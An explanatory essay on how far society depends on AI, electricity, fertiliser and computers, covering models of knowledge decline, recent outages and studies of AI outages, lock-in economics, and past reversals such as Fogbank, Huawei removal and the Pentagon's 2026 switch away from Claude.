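Acemoglu and colleagues built a model of how far such a decline could go. It separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. Other people get almost all the benefit of this addition, so she doesn't consider it when she decides how hard to work.

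In the simplest version of the model, a decision succeeds only if the doctor gets both the general medicine and the particular case right. Suppose she has an 80 percent chance of being right about the medicine. Studying the patient closely raises her chance of being right about the case from 50 to 90 percent, and so raises her chance of success from 40 to 72 percent. If she is willing to make the effort for any gain above 20 percentage points, she studies the patient closely, because the gain is 32 points.

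Now suppose an AI gets the case right 85 percent of the time, and her own study would raise that to 95. Studying would add only 8 points to her chance of success, so she stops and relies on the AI. Her chance of success falls from 72 to 68 percent, but she is better off because she avoids effort that mattered as much to her as 20 points. She also stops adding to general knowledge, and if all doctors do the same, that knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear. Once the chance of being right about the medicine has fallen to 40 percent, studying the case is no longer worth the effort, even if someone takes the AI away.

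General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + E) + Σ².

X is how precisely people know the current state of their field, X′ is its value in the next period, E is the new information their learning produces, and Σ² is how much the field changes in the meantime. If Σ² is 0.1 and X and E are both 5, knowledge stays at 5. If people produce half as much new information, it settles at 3.9, a loss of 22 percent. If they produce none, it falls below 1 within ten periods and continues towards zero. So if people reduce their effort partway and keep it there, knowledge declines but doesn't disappear. It collapses completely only if they keep reducing their effort as knowledge declines.

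In the model, whether AI can eliminate general knowledge depends on how steeply the burden of effort rises. An effort of e carries a burden of e^a/a, and if a is below 1.25, a society whose knowledge has fallen close to zero can't recover. When a is 1.25, a 10 percent fall in what effort is worth makes people cut their effort by 34 percent. When a is higher, they cut it by less, and AI can erode general knowledge but not eliminate it.

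Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how strongly people respond, although their conclusions depend on it. The strength of the response probably differs between fields. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives professions with compulsory training as an example of fields where learning would hold up better. A doctor who has to pass an exam will study for it however capable her AI is, while an amateur investor doesn't have to study at all.

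In the main version of the model, AI contributes no general knowledge of its own. This is a strong assumption, and Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. When they let AI produce some general knowledge, that part remains after a collapse. They also assume that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone with no general knowledge. That is plausible for a doctor weighing two treatments, but less so for a driver who follows directions without knowing the city.

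The model also simplifies by assuming that each generation acts once and is then replaced by an identical one. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real generations overlap and that people differ, and argues that a model that included older people would behave differently. Grandparents who learned before AI can pass on what they know for as long as they live.

People might also use the time they save to learn something else, and Kallel and El Louadi think the central argument would fail if people did this systematically and shared the results. Park and colleagues tested the idea in a version of their model with two skills. Moving effort from the first skill to the second raised total skill slightly while AI was good at the first and bad at the second, but people lost both skills once AI was good at both.

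If the model is right, people could be better off with AI that is less accurate than it could be, so Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting AI's accuracy. But they also find that better ways of pooling what people learn help no matter how accurate the AI is.

### What AI loses when people stop contributing

People who delegate to AI stop writing what models learn from, so society's dependence on AI reduces the public knowledge that AI itself depends on. Acemoglu and colleagues say that AI would have too little to work with if people stopped experimenting and discovering things, but in their main model the AI stays equally accurate however little people know. Kallel and El Louadi describe the full loop, in which better AI leads people to learn less and the AI then gets worse because it draws on the same knowledge.

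That loop could partly correct itself. If AI got worse, people would have more reason to study again, as long as enough general knowledge remained to make studying worthwhile. Mills's prediction that AI can't replace the people it learns from relies on something like this correction.

But AI companies may lose much less than the public does. When a programmer takes her error to an AI assistant, the assistant can propose a fix and run the program to test it. If the fix doesn't work, she will probably say so. The company that runs the assistant then has a record of the problem, the failed attempts and the solution, which is often more than she would have posted on Stack Overflow. Whether the company may train on that record depends on its terms and her settings. Other programmers and rival AI companies can't read it, so knowledge that used to be public stays with one company, and people who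 want it have to ask that company's AI.

AI models can also distort the knowledge people still share. People repeat views they got from an AI in their own writing, and the next model trains on that writing. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues studied a system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds its conclusions back to them. They found that if the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Systems trained on local or specialised data did improve learning, and replacing several of them with a single global system made learning worse in at least one respect. This problem differs from model collapse because the errors reach the next model through people's beliefs.

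AI would lose more from a shortage of the experts whom developers still pay to demonstrate work and judge results. If beginners use AI as Shen and Tamkin's low scorers did, fewer of them will become good enough to do this work or to notice when the AI is wrong. But the shortage would develop slowly. A profession that stopped training newcomers today would still have half its experts in twenty years. Cotra thinks AI will probably need ten years to become self-sufficient, while Lee expects it to need more than forty.

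## What stops when the machines stop

Losing a skill does little harm while the machine that replaced it keeps working. Whether people could manage without the machine depends on what it does, how long it is off and how much warning they have. A town can get through a day without card payments, but its residents would have to leave if the water pumps stopped for a month.

### Fertiliser and the next harvest

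The largest dependence, which most people never see, is on the Haber–Bosch process. It combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, to make ammonia, which supplies nitrogen in a form that crops can absorb through their roots. Vaclav Smil estimated in *Enriching the Earth* (2001) that without this process, farms could not have fed about 40 percent of the people then alive on the diets of the time. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) puts the share at 48 percent. Our World in Data estimates that the process fed about 3.5 billion people in 2015. If the share has stayed the same, the number is now close to four billion.

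Many of these people also depend on trade. Rosa and Gabrielli (2023) estimated that imported nitrogen fertiliser feeds 1.07 billion people, and that fertiliser made from imported gas feeds another 710 million.

These estimates assume that people keep eating as they do now, with a large part of the harvest fed to animals, so closing the ammonia plants would not necessarily starve half of humanity. In *Redefining agricultural yields*, Cassidy and colleagues (2013) found that of every 100 calories farmers grow, people eat 55 directly, animals eat 36, and 9 become fuel and other products. Only about 4 of the animals' 36 calories come back as meat, milk and eggs, so people get about 59 calories in all.

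David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, has studied how people could eat if industry stopped. With Cole and others, he argued in *Feeding Everyone if Industry Is Disabled* (2016) that people could avoid mass starvation by farming more land, wasting less, and eating crops that now go to animals and fuel. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, estimates how far crop yields would fall if a catastrophe shut down electricity and industry worldwide for more than a year. In the first year, farmers would ration their remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall by 15 to 37 percent. Once these supplies ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 percent lower than today. Some regions in Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75 percent,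 while most African countries would lose much less because their farms use fewer industrial inputs.

People now get 59 calories of food for every 100 calories of crops that farmers grow. If the harvest of every crop fell by 48 percent, farmers would grow 52 calories for every 100 they grow now. If people ate all 52, they would have about 12 percent less food than they get today. That would cause hunger, but it would not necessarily kill half the population.

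The calculation leaves out the hardest part, getting the food to people. Without diesel and electricity, a surplus in Iowa can't reach Chicago, let alone Cairo. The calculation also assumes that farmers would slaughter most of their animals, that governments would share food across borders, and that people would agree to all this within months.

If only fertiliser were lost, there would at least be some warning before food ran short. Trucks and mills would keep running, and stored harvests would be unaffected. The world usually holds enough grain for three to four months, though much of it is in China. Governments would have until the next harvest to ration food and cut back on livestock.

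### Electricity and the next hour

Society has far less time when the electricity fails. Lifts and trains stop immediately. Mobile phone masts typically have batteries for a few hours, and hospitals have generators with a limited supply of fuel. Taps run until the water towers are empty. Petrol stations need power for their pumps, so refuelling the generators becomes hard. *What Happens During a Blackout* (Petermann and colleagues, 2011), a study for the German parliament, concluded that after a few days, authorities could no longer supply everyone in a large blacked-out region with essential goods and services.

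Restarting a grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers begin with a few that don't, such as hydroelectric dams, and reconnect one area at a time while keeping supply and demand in balance. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid came within five minutes of a complete collapse that could have taken weeks to reverse. Operators prevented it by cutting power to millions of homes, some of them for days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

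Puerto Rico had a much longer blackout after Hurricane Maria destroyed most of its grid in September 2017. Crews needed about eleven months to reconnect the last customers. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than usual died in the first six months, or about one in every 1,100 inhabitants. Both the storm and the blackout contributed to those deaths. Society survived, but ships and aircraft brought generators, fuel, food and repair crews from the mainland, and a whole continent without power would have no mainland to send such help.

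### Three failures between 2024 and 2025

Most interruptions are much shorter. The figures in this table measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Interruption | How long it lasted | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike failure, July 2024 | 78 minutes until the company withdrew the update, and days of repairs | $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft (Parametrix, an insurance firm) |
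| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | About 10 to 16 hours in most places | €1.6 billion in Spain (CEOE, the Spanish employers' federation) |
| Amazon cloud outage, October 2025 | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million in insured losses (CyberCube, a risk analysis firm) |

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the operating system. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash, then crash again whenever they restarted. Withdrawing the update didn't help the computers that were already stuck, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million had crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand, and many British family doctors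 went back to pen and paper.

The Iberian blackout began at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 and cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. An expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced it to excessive voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, so more generators disconnected. Operators rebuilt the grid using dams, gas plants and power from France and Morocco, and had restored almost all of it by the next morning. In the meantime, rescuers helped about 35,000 train passengers, shops took cash, and people got their news from battery radios.

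News reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, some of them from generator fumes. The true number may be higher. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) found about 90 additional deaths in New York during the blackout of August 2003, most of them not from accidents. Such deaths show up only when someone compares total deaths with the number in a normal week.

The cloud outage began when two automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, conflicted while updating the list of internet addresses for a database service in Virginia. One program replaced the current list with an older version, which the other then deleted as out of date, leaving no addresses. Other programs, including many of AWS's own, could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the list in under three hours, but clearing the backlog took until the afternoon. Snapchat, Signal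 and several British banks had problems, and most of their users just waited for service to return.

Financial losses are a poor measure of how much people depend on a system. The CrowdStrike failure seems to have cost more than the Iberian blackout, partly because it affected companies all over the world. But if both had lasted two weeks, the CrowdStrike failure would have severely disrupted airlines, while the blackout would have killed a great many people.

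### How a shared supplier spreads a failure

A hospital that keeps its patient records in two systems expects one to work when the other fails. If each is down 1 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if every failure starts in a data centre they share, both will be down 1 percent of the time, or more than three and a half days a year, and the second system will add no protection.

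The hospital may not know that it relies on AWS. It buys its records system from one company and its messaging system from another, and either might rent from AWS or use a supplier that does. A bank that had never heard of the database in Virginia could still lose its app when the address list disappeared.

Power and communications depend on each other in a more dangerous way. Grid engineers need phones and data links to coordinate a restart, and phone masts and data centres need power. If a power cut outlasts the backup batteries, each system's failure delays the other's recovery.

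AI companies share suppliers too. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI, cloud computing and related services between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the outages that affected developers and for which AI companies stated a cause, 27 percent came from cloud suppliers. That figure is uncertain because 95 percent of the companies' status reports gave no cause. In one clear case, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and many other services.

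### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban four weeks later. The ban was sudden and applied to one country, which let researchers use GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied over 8,000 users within weeks of the ban. Among users who belonged to a company or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of their software fell by about 50 percent for two business days, then recovered. Other measures of their output didn't change significantly. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose sharply, as did use of Tor, an anonymous browsing network. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected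 that programmers had lost time getting around the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky did not reproduce the 50 percent figure when they replaced the first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 users that used different measures of output. They found that the ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of programmers' output. However, it reduced the share of users who resolved a reported problem on an average day, which was about 1.4 percent, by about 0.45 percentage points, or nearly a third. Users with newer accounts were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them wrong answers or distracting them.

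That study covered only four working days after the ban. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Code* that this is too short, since programmers design, write and test software over weeks. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for about four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent. The least experienced lost the most, which seems to contradict Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding that beginners improved. Both findings could be true, because that improvement was already fading by the end of the first week and might have turned into a loss later.

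Neither result suggests that Italian programmers were dependent on ChatGPT in Baldwin's sense. But rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. The studies therefore measured the loss of one tool, five months after its release, when programmers handed over far less of their work than they do now.

Investors reacted more strongly to the ban than the output figures would justify. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the shares of Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9 percent worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies. Share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, and in April 2023 investors did not know that the ban would last only a month.

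### Outages since 2025

Wu used his register of outages to test dependence on more recent AI. He matched the outages with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a blockchain that publicly records the trading programs people release and the trades those programs make. Many of the programs buy a digital currency where it is cheap and sell it where it is more expensive.

When Anthropic's or OpenAI's services were down for eight hours, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 67 percent of normal that day. It was 82 percent the next day and 66 percent the day after, then rose to 123 percent on the fourth day, though this increase could be chance. Over the four days, about 15 percent fewer traders than usual released a program, with a confidence interval from almost no loss to 31 percent. The outage therefore seems to have delayed some of the work and prevented some of it,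 at least for a while.

The trading programs that were already running carried on as usual. Trades that exploit price differences stayed at 99 percent of their normal level during outages, with a confidence interval of 96 to 102 percent. These programs have to react within milliseconds, and a request to a language model takes seconds, so the traders can't use one while trading. (One kind of transaction, the forced sale of a borrower's collateral, was much rarer during outages. Wu couldn't explain this, but the drop didn't consistently start and end with the outages.)

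So these traders depend on AI to write software but not to run it. If the AI went down, they would stop getting new software, but the programs they already have would keep running.

People seem to use AI while they trade stocks. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, concluded that many investors let ChatGPT influence their decisions. Trading volume fell significantly when ChatGPT was down, especially in shares of companies that had just published news, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Markets stayed open, though, and an investor who waits a few hours to read a company's results may lose nothing.

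Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace during outages, apparently because they had learned its methods. The Polish colonoscopy study found the opposite. The results may differ because the support agents read and used the assistant's suggested answers, while the doctors only had to look where the software pointed.

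For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. The participants put tasks off, accepted lower standards in their writing, and sometimes worked overtime. They also asked other people for help, which they had avoided because it felt like imposing, and two found this more useful than the AI.

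*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial, which blocked AI assistants for 625 American ChatGPT users, half of them for two weeks and half for one day. The two-week group spent no more time working than the others and felt slightly less lonely. The trial didn't measure how much work they finished, so they may have done less in the same hours.

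Both studies probably understate how much people lose when they go without AI, because those who couldn't do without it had good reason not to take part. The American trial accepted only people willing to give it up for $40 a week. One of the South Korean students said she would not have joined if a programming assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

### When a government switched off Claude Fable 5

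Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those it employed, on national security grounds. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that Anthropic couldn't guarantee that it would block only foreigners, so it disabled Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. The suspension lasted about 18 days.

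Users had an obvious substitute because Anthropic's other models stayed up. Within five hours of the order, programs that requested Fable 5 received an error message directing them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026) reports that new conversations switched to Opus 4.8 or the user's default model, while existing Fable 5 conversations ended in an error. *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (Rambler, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 came back, subscribers complained mainly that Anthropic had cut their free access to about a week at half the usual limit.

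Nobody seems to have measured how much work users lost, but it was probably little, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few people could have reorganised their work around it. The episode is better evidence of how little warning users can get than of how much they depend on AI. Customers outside the United States lost the model within hours because of a decision their governments had no part in, and Britain's AI minister responded by raising the question of technological sovereignty.

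Switching would be harder if a whole company failed, because its rivals might not have room for its customers. Suppose three companies each serve a third of all users and run at 80 percent of capacity. If one fails, demand on the other two rises to 120 percent of their capacity, and one request in six goes unanswered.

### What society could lose and survive

In July 2026, 22 percent of American firms were using AI, according to the US Census Bureau. By comparison, practically all American firms use electricity. The AI figure is a poor measure of dependence because it includes a shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot but leaves out one whose suppliers couldn't operate without AI.

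It does allow a rough guess at how much output would fall without AI. If every worker at those firms became 6.4 percent less productive, as the Italian developers did, and the firms were of average size, total output would fall by about 1.4 percent. The loss could be larger, because today's AI does much more than the ChatGPT of 2023 and large firms use it more than small ones. Even if it were three times as large, it would be about 4 percent, similar to the fall in American output during the recession of 2007–2009. That would be painful, and some young programmers might have to learn parts of their job that they had never done without AI, but people would still have food, water and heat.

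Losing computers altogether would be far worse. The world fed itself with almost no computers in 1950, but it had 2.5 billion people, and it still had the clerks, paper files and telephone operators that computers later replaced. Banks, ports and grid operators could probably improvise for a few days, as airlines and doctors did in July 2024. After a month without computers, it would be hard to keep the power on or move enough food. Past outages are little guide to a total loss, because most of the world's computers kept working in each of them.

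Society could not give up electricity or synthetic fertiliser quickly enough for anyone alive today to accept the consequences. Without outside help, a large region might survive days without power, with hundreds or thousands of deaths, but a year would probably kill a substantial part of its population. Losing fertiliser would leave more time to prepare. Going by the calorie figures, most people could probably survive its loss if everything else worked and governments shared the available food. They would eat much less meat, and the poorest importing countries would be in the greatest danger.

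AI is the easiest of these to do without because people still mostly use it to prepare work that other people and machines carry out. But if grid operators let AI run their control rooms and stopped employing people who could take over, an AI outage would cause a power cut.

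## Why dependence is hard to undo, and what past reversals cost

The best-known argument that society can't undo its dependence on machines describes a gradual drift in which nobody ever decides to give up control. For example, a grid operator that handed its control rooms to AI could keep its current engineers but stop replacing those who retired, saving a little more money each year.

### The passage in Kurzweil's book

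In autumn 1998 the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave part of the manuscript of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, to Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that a passage headed "The New Luddite Challenge" troubled him most. He learned only on the next page that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

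Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. He expects people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, rather than hand over power on purpose or have machines seize it. Society also becomes more complex, until people can no longer make the decisions that keep it running. By then they can't switch the machines off, because they depend on them so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

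It is hard to fault a hospital for starting to rely on a machine that chooses treatments better than doctors do, since refusing to use it would harm patients. But the hospital will probably compare only today's results with and without the machine, and overlook how its choice affects anyone's ability to stop using it later. Imagine a power company that has twenty controllers and would need eight to run the grid by hand. Replacing a controller with software saves $100,000 a year. The company can replace twelve and still have enough people. Replacing the thirteenth saves the same $100,000 but leaves too few, and the company may not notice, especially if it has never tried to run the grid by hand and doesn't know that it takes eight people.

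The last step is weaker because, like Butler's letter, the passage considers only switching off all the machines at once. People could instead take back one task at a time and get the replacement working before they shut down the old system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate a great deal may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. On their account, delegation leads to a permanent loss of control only if those disappear too. Kaczynski's conclusion therefore depends on whether people lose them while delegating.

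Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was probably right, but Forster's citizens came to accept bad music and foul bathwater in the same way. Joy called for researchers to give up work on the most dangerous technologies, those that can copy themselves. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and oversight instead. If he was right that nobody can stop a technology from arriving, it matters more whether people can give it up after adopting it.

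### How an early lead becomes lock-in

Alternatives often disappear because a technology improves as more people use it. Users attract developers, training courses and compatible products, which attract more users. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models competition between two such technologies and shows that chance events can commit a whole market to one, even if the other would have served it better. Economists call this lock-in, because each user is then worse off leaving the technology than staying with it.

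A small version of his model has two systems, A and B. Half of all customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each customer values the preferred system at 20 points and the other at 15, and either system is worth 2 more points for every earlier customer who chose it. Customers arrive one at a time, in random order.

| Customer | Naturally prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
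| 1 | A | 20 | 15 | A |
| 2 | B | 17 | 20 | B |
| 3 | A | 22 | 17 | A |
| 4 | A | 24 | 17 | A |
| 5 | A | 26 | 17 | A |
| 6 | B | 23 | 22 | A |

The sixth customer prefers B but chooses A, because A already has three more customers than B. From then on everybody chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. With these numbers, a market locks in after only nine customers on average, and either system is equally likely to win. A subsidy of just over 1 point would have kept the sixth customer with B. By the time A has 99 customers and B has one, the subsidy would have to exceed 191 points. This is why Arthur thought ordinary taxes and subsidies could not easily change the outcome. He also found that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who expect A to win have another reason to choose it.

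Neither system in the table is better overall, but users can also settle on a system that ends up worse. Suppose A starts at 10 points and gains 1 for every ten users, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first user chooses A, and so does everyone after. After a hundred users, A is worth 20 points. B would have been worth 34 with the same number of users, but it has none, so it is still worth 4.

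Everyone in that market would gain by moving to B together, but anyone who moved alone would lose. Railways have faced the same problem. *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge (the distance between the rails) is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it. Most railways in the American South used a wider gauge than the rest of the country until 1886. They then agreed on a date, prepared for months, and moved one rail inward along roughly 11,500 miles of track in about two days. Lock-in is therefore not always permanent, but ending it may require an agreement that the market doesn't produce by itself.

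### When leaving pays

A single organisation can usually work out whether to leave. Let g be what it gains each year from the new arrangement, T the number of years it will keep it, S the cost of switching, ℓ the monthly loss during the change, and m the number of months the change takes. Leaving pays if

gT > S + ℓm.

For example, suppose a hospital group could save $1 million a year by changing its scheduling system. New software and retraining would cost $3 million, and delays and mistakes would cost another $500,000 a month for six months. The total is $6 million, so the group would have to keep the new system for more than six years to save money overall. Meanwhile, staff keep building their routines around the old system. If that raises the cost of software and retraining by 20 percent a year, that cost reaches about $7.5 million after five years. The total is then $10.5 million, which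 is more than the new system would save in ten years.

The gain can also be a disaster avoided. Removing a 2 percent yearly chance of losing $50 million is worth $1 million a year. If the chance is only 0.02 percent, removing it is worth $10,000 a year. When the hospital group first buys the system, it may not know which figure is right. Finding out may take years of use, and the cost of switching rises in the meantime.

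David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but can't yet tell what harm it will do. Once they can tell, it has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes can be corrected cheaply. The dilemma doesn't always hold. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans for decades before scientists found that they damage the ozone layer. Yet rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, nine years after they signed the Montreal Protocol, because chemical companies developed substitutes and the treaty also bound their competitors.

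Competition can prevent a reversal that would benefit everyone. If AI cuts the cost of delivering a parcel from $5.00 to $4.50, a delivery company that returns to human dispatchers will lose customers to one that doesn't. Two companies worried about depending on AI might be glad to give it up together, but neither would want to go first. Armies face the same problem and have more to lose. A law can solve the problem for companies in one country, but countries that compete with each other need a treaty and a way to check that everyone is keeping it.

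### Knowledge that has to be learned again

The rule for when leaving is worthwhile assumes that there is an alternative to switch to. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that even a technology as well documented as the atomic bomb could partly disappear. The weapon designers they interviewed relied, like the chip workers in Lee's example, on tacit knowledge picked up from experienced colleagues. Countries that tried to copy the bomb also took years, even with a lot of help. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies inside the American project, but didn't test a bomb until 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to work on that project, tested its first in 1952.

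MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and nobody took their place, nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work, but it would have some advantages over the first inventors, including knowing that a bomb is possible.

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it around 1989, then decided in 2000 to make more to refurbish its W76 warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the records they had, but the material didn't come out right. According to an account from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, they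 eventually found that the old process had left an essential impurity in one of the ingredients, and that modern cleaning methods removed it. The original workers hadn't recorded the impurity's role because they didn't know about it.

Relearning how to make Fogbank took about eight years from the decision to restart production. The problem cost about $69 million and delayed the warhead programme by at least a year. Those losses were small for a nuclear weapons programme, and the agency still had samples of the original material, a few records and some former workers. A country that had forgotten how to make fertiliser could not have waited eight years to relearn it.

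The US Navy reversed course sooner and far more easily. It relied so much on satellite positioning that in 2006 it ended all training in celestial navigation, which is working out a ship's position from the angles of the sun and stars. Because an enemy can jam satellite signals or attack the satellites, the Navy brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011 and for students at the Naval Academy in 2015. The academy needed only a few hours of lessons. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject and helped design the new training, and ships still carried sextants. A position from the stars is typically accurate to a mile or two, so the Navy regained a usable backup for satellites but not a replacement.

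These two cases differ mainly in whether somebody had kept practising. The number of people can be small, as long as they include teachers.

### Removing Huawei and keeping cash

In July 2020 the British government ordered mobile networks to remove all equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It feared that American sanctions would make the equipment less secure. It estimated that this and its earlier restrictions would cost up to £2 billion, or about £30 per inhabitant, and delay 5G by two to three years. Long notice kept the cost down, because networks regularly replace old equipment anyway. Even so, the government had to extend an earlier deadline for the most sensitive part of the networks to the end of 2023, and BT, the largest operator, missed the new deadline.

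The United States found the same kind of reversal harder, although its largest carriers used almost no Huawei equipment. Many small rural carriers had bought it because it was cheap, and they couldn't afford to replace it. Congress passed a law offering to pay, and set aside $1.9 billion in 2020. The carriers' approved costs came to nearly $5 billion, so the government at first covered only about 40 percent of each claim. Some carriers warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress did not provide the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024, more than four years after passing the law.

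Substitutes for Huawei equipment were available throughout, and both governments' orders applied to all their carriers at once, so no company lost customers by going first. The remaining obstacles were the price and who would pay it. Both countries were clearly rich enough to afford the removal, but it was still much harder to carry out than to announce.

Sweden is trying to preserve cash, an alternative to digital payment that it has nearly lost. The share of Swedes who paid for their latest purchase in cash fell from 39 percent in 2010 to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. The feedback Arthur described for technologies works in reverse for cash. Shops that receive little cash stop accepting it, so people stop carrying it, and banks close the branches that handle it. Niklas Arvidsson and colleagues estimated in 2018 that accepting cash stops being profitable for shops once it falls below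 about 7 percent of their sales.

A 2019 law requires Sweden's largest banks to keep cash services within reach of nearly everyone. The banks pay much of the cost and get little in return, which is why they didn't do this voluntarily. The government has also advised households to keep some cash at home in case of a crisis or war, and the Riksbank, the central bank, wants shops that sell food, medicine and other essentials to be required to accept cash. Cash use is no longer falling as quickly, but it remains low. Sweden seems to have a good chance of keeping cash as a backup, but almost no chance of returning to it for everyday payments.

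### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The closest test of such a reversal with AI is the US Defense Department's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026. In February, Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of the month, a day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon had six months, PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports.

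Claude was already part of many other systems. CBS News reported that the department's instructions covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), the instructions allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

The deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, because two successive memos each set a new 180-day period. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) adds that the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Contractors also struggled to find where they were using Claude, because software companies build on each other's products.

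The people who had to make the change often didn't want to. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff delayed because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. One federal agency's technology chief planned to go slowly, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle. This is close to Arthur's finding about expectations, since people who think a technology will come back have less reason to leave it. Some staff who had lost Claude went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. One contractor's chief executive said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

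The change went faster than that. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90 percent of the work had already moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying Maven had moved "months ago". Maven is a platform run by the company Palantir that the military uses to organise intelligence and identify possible targets.

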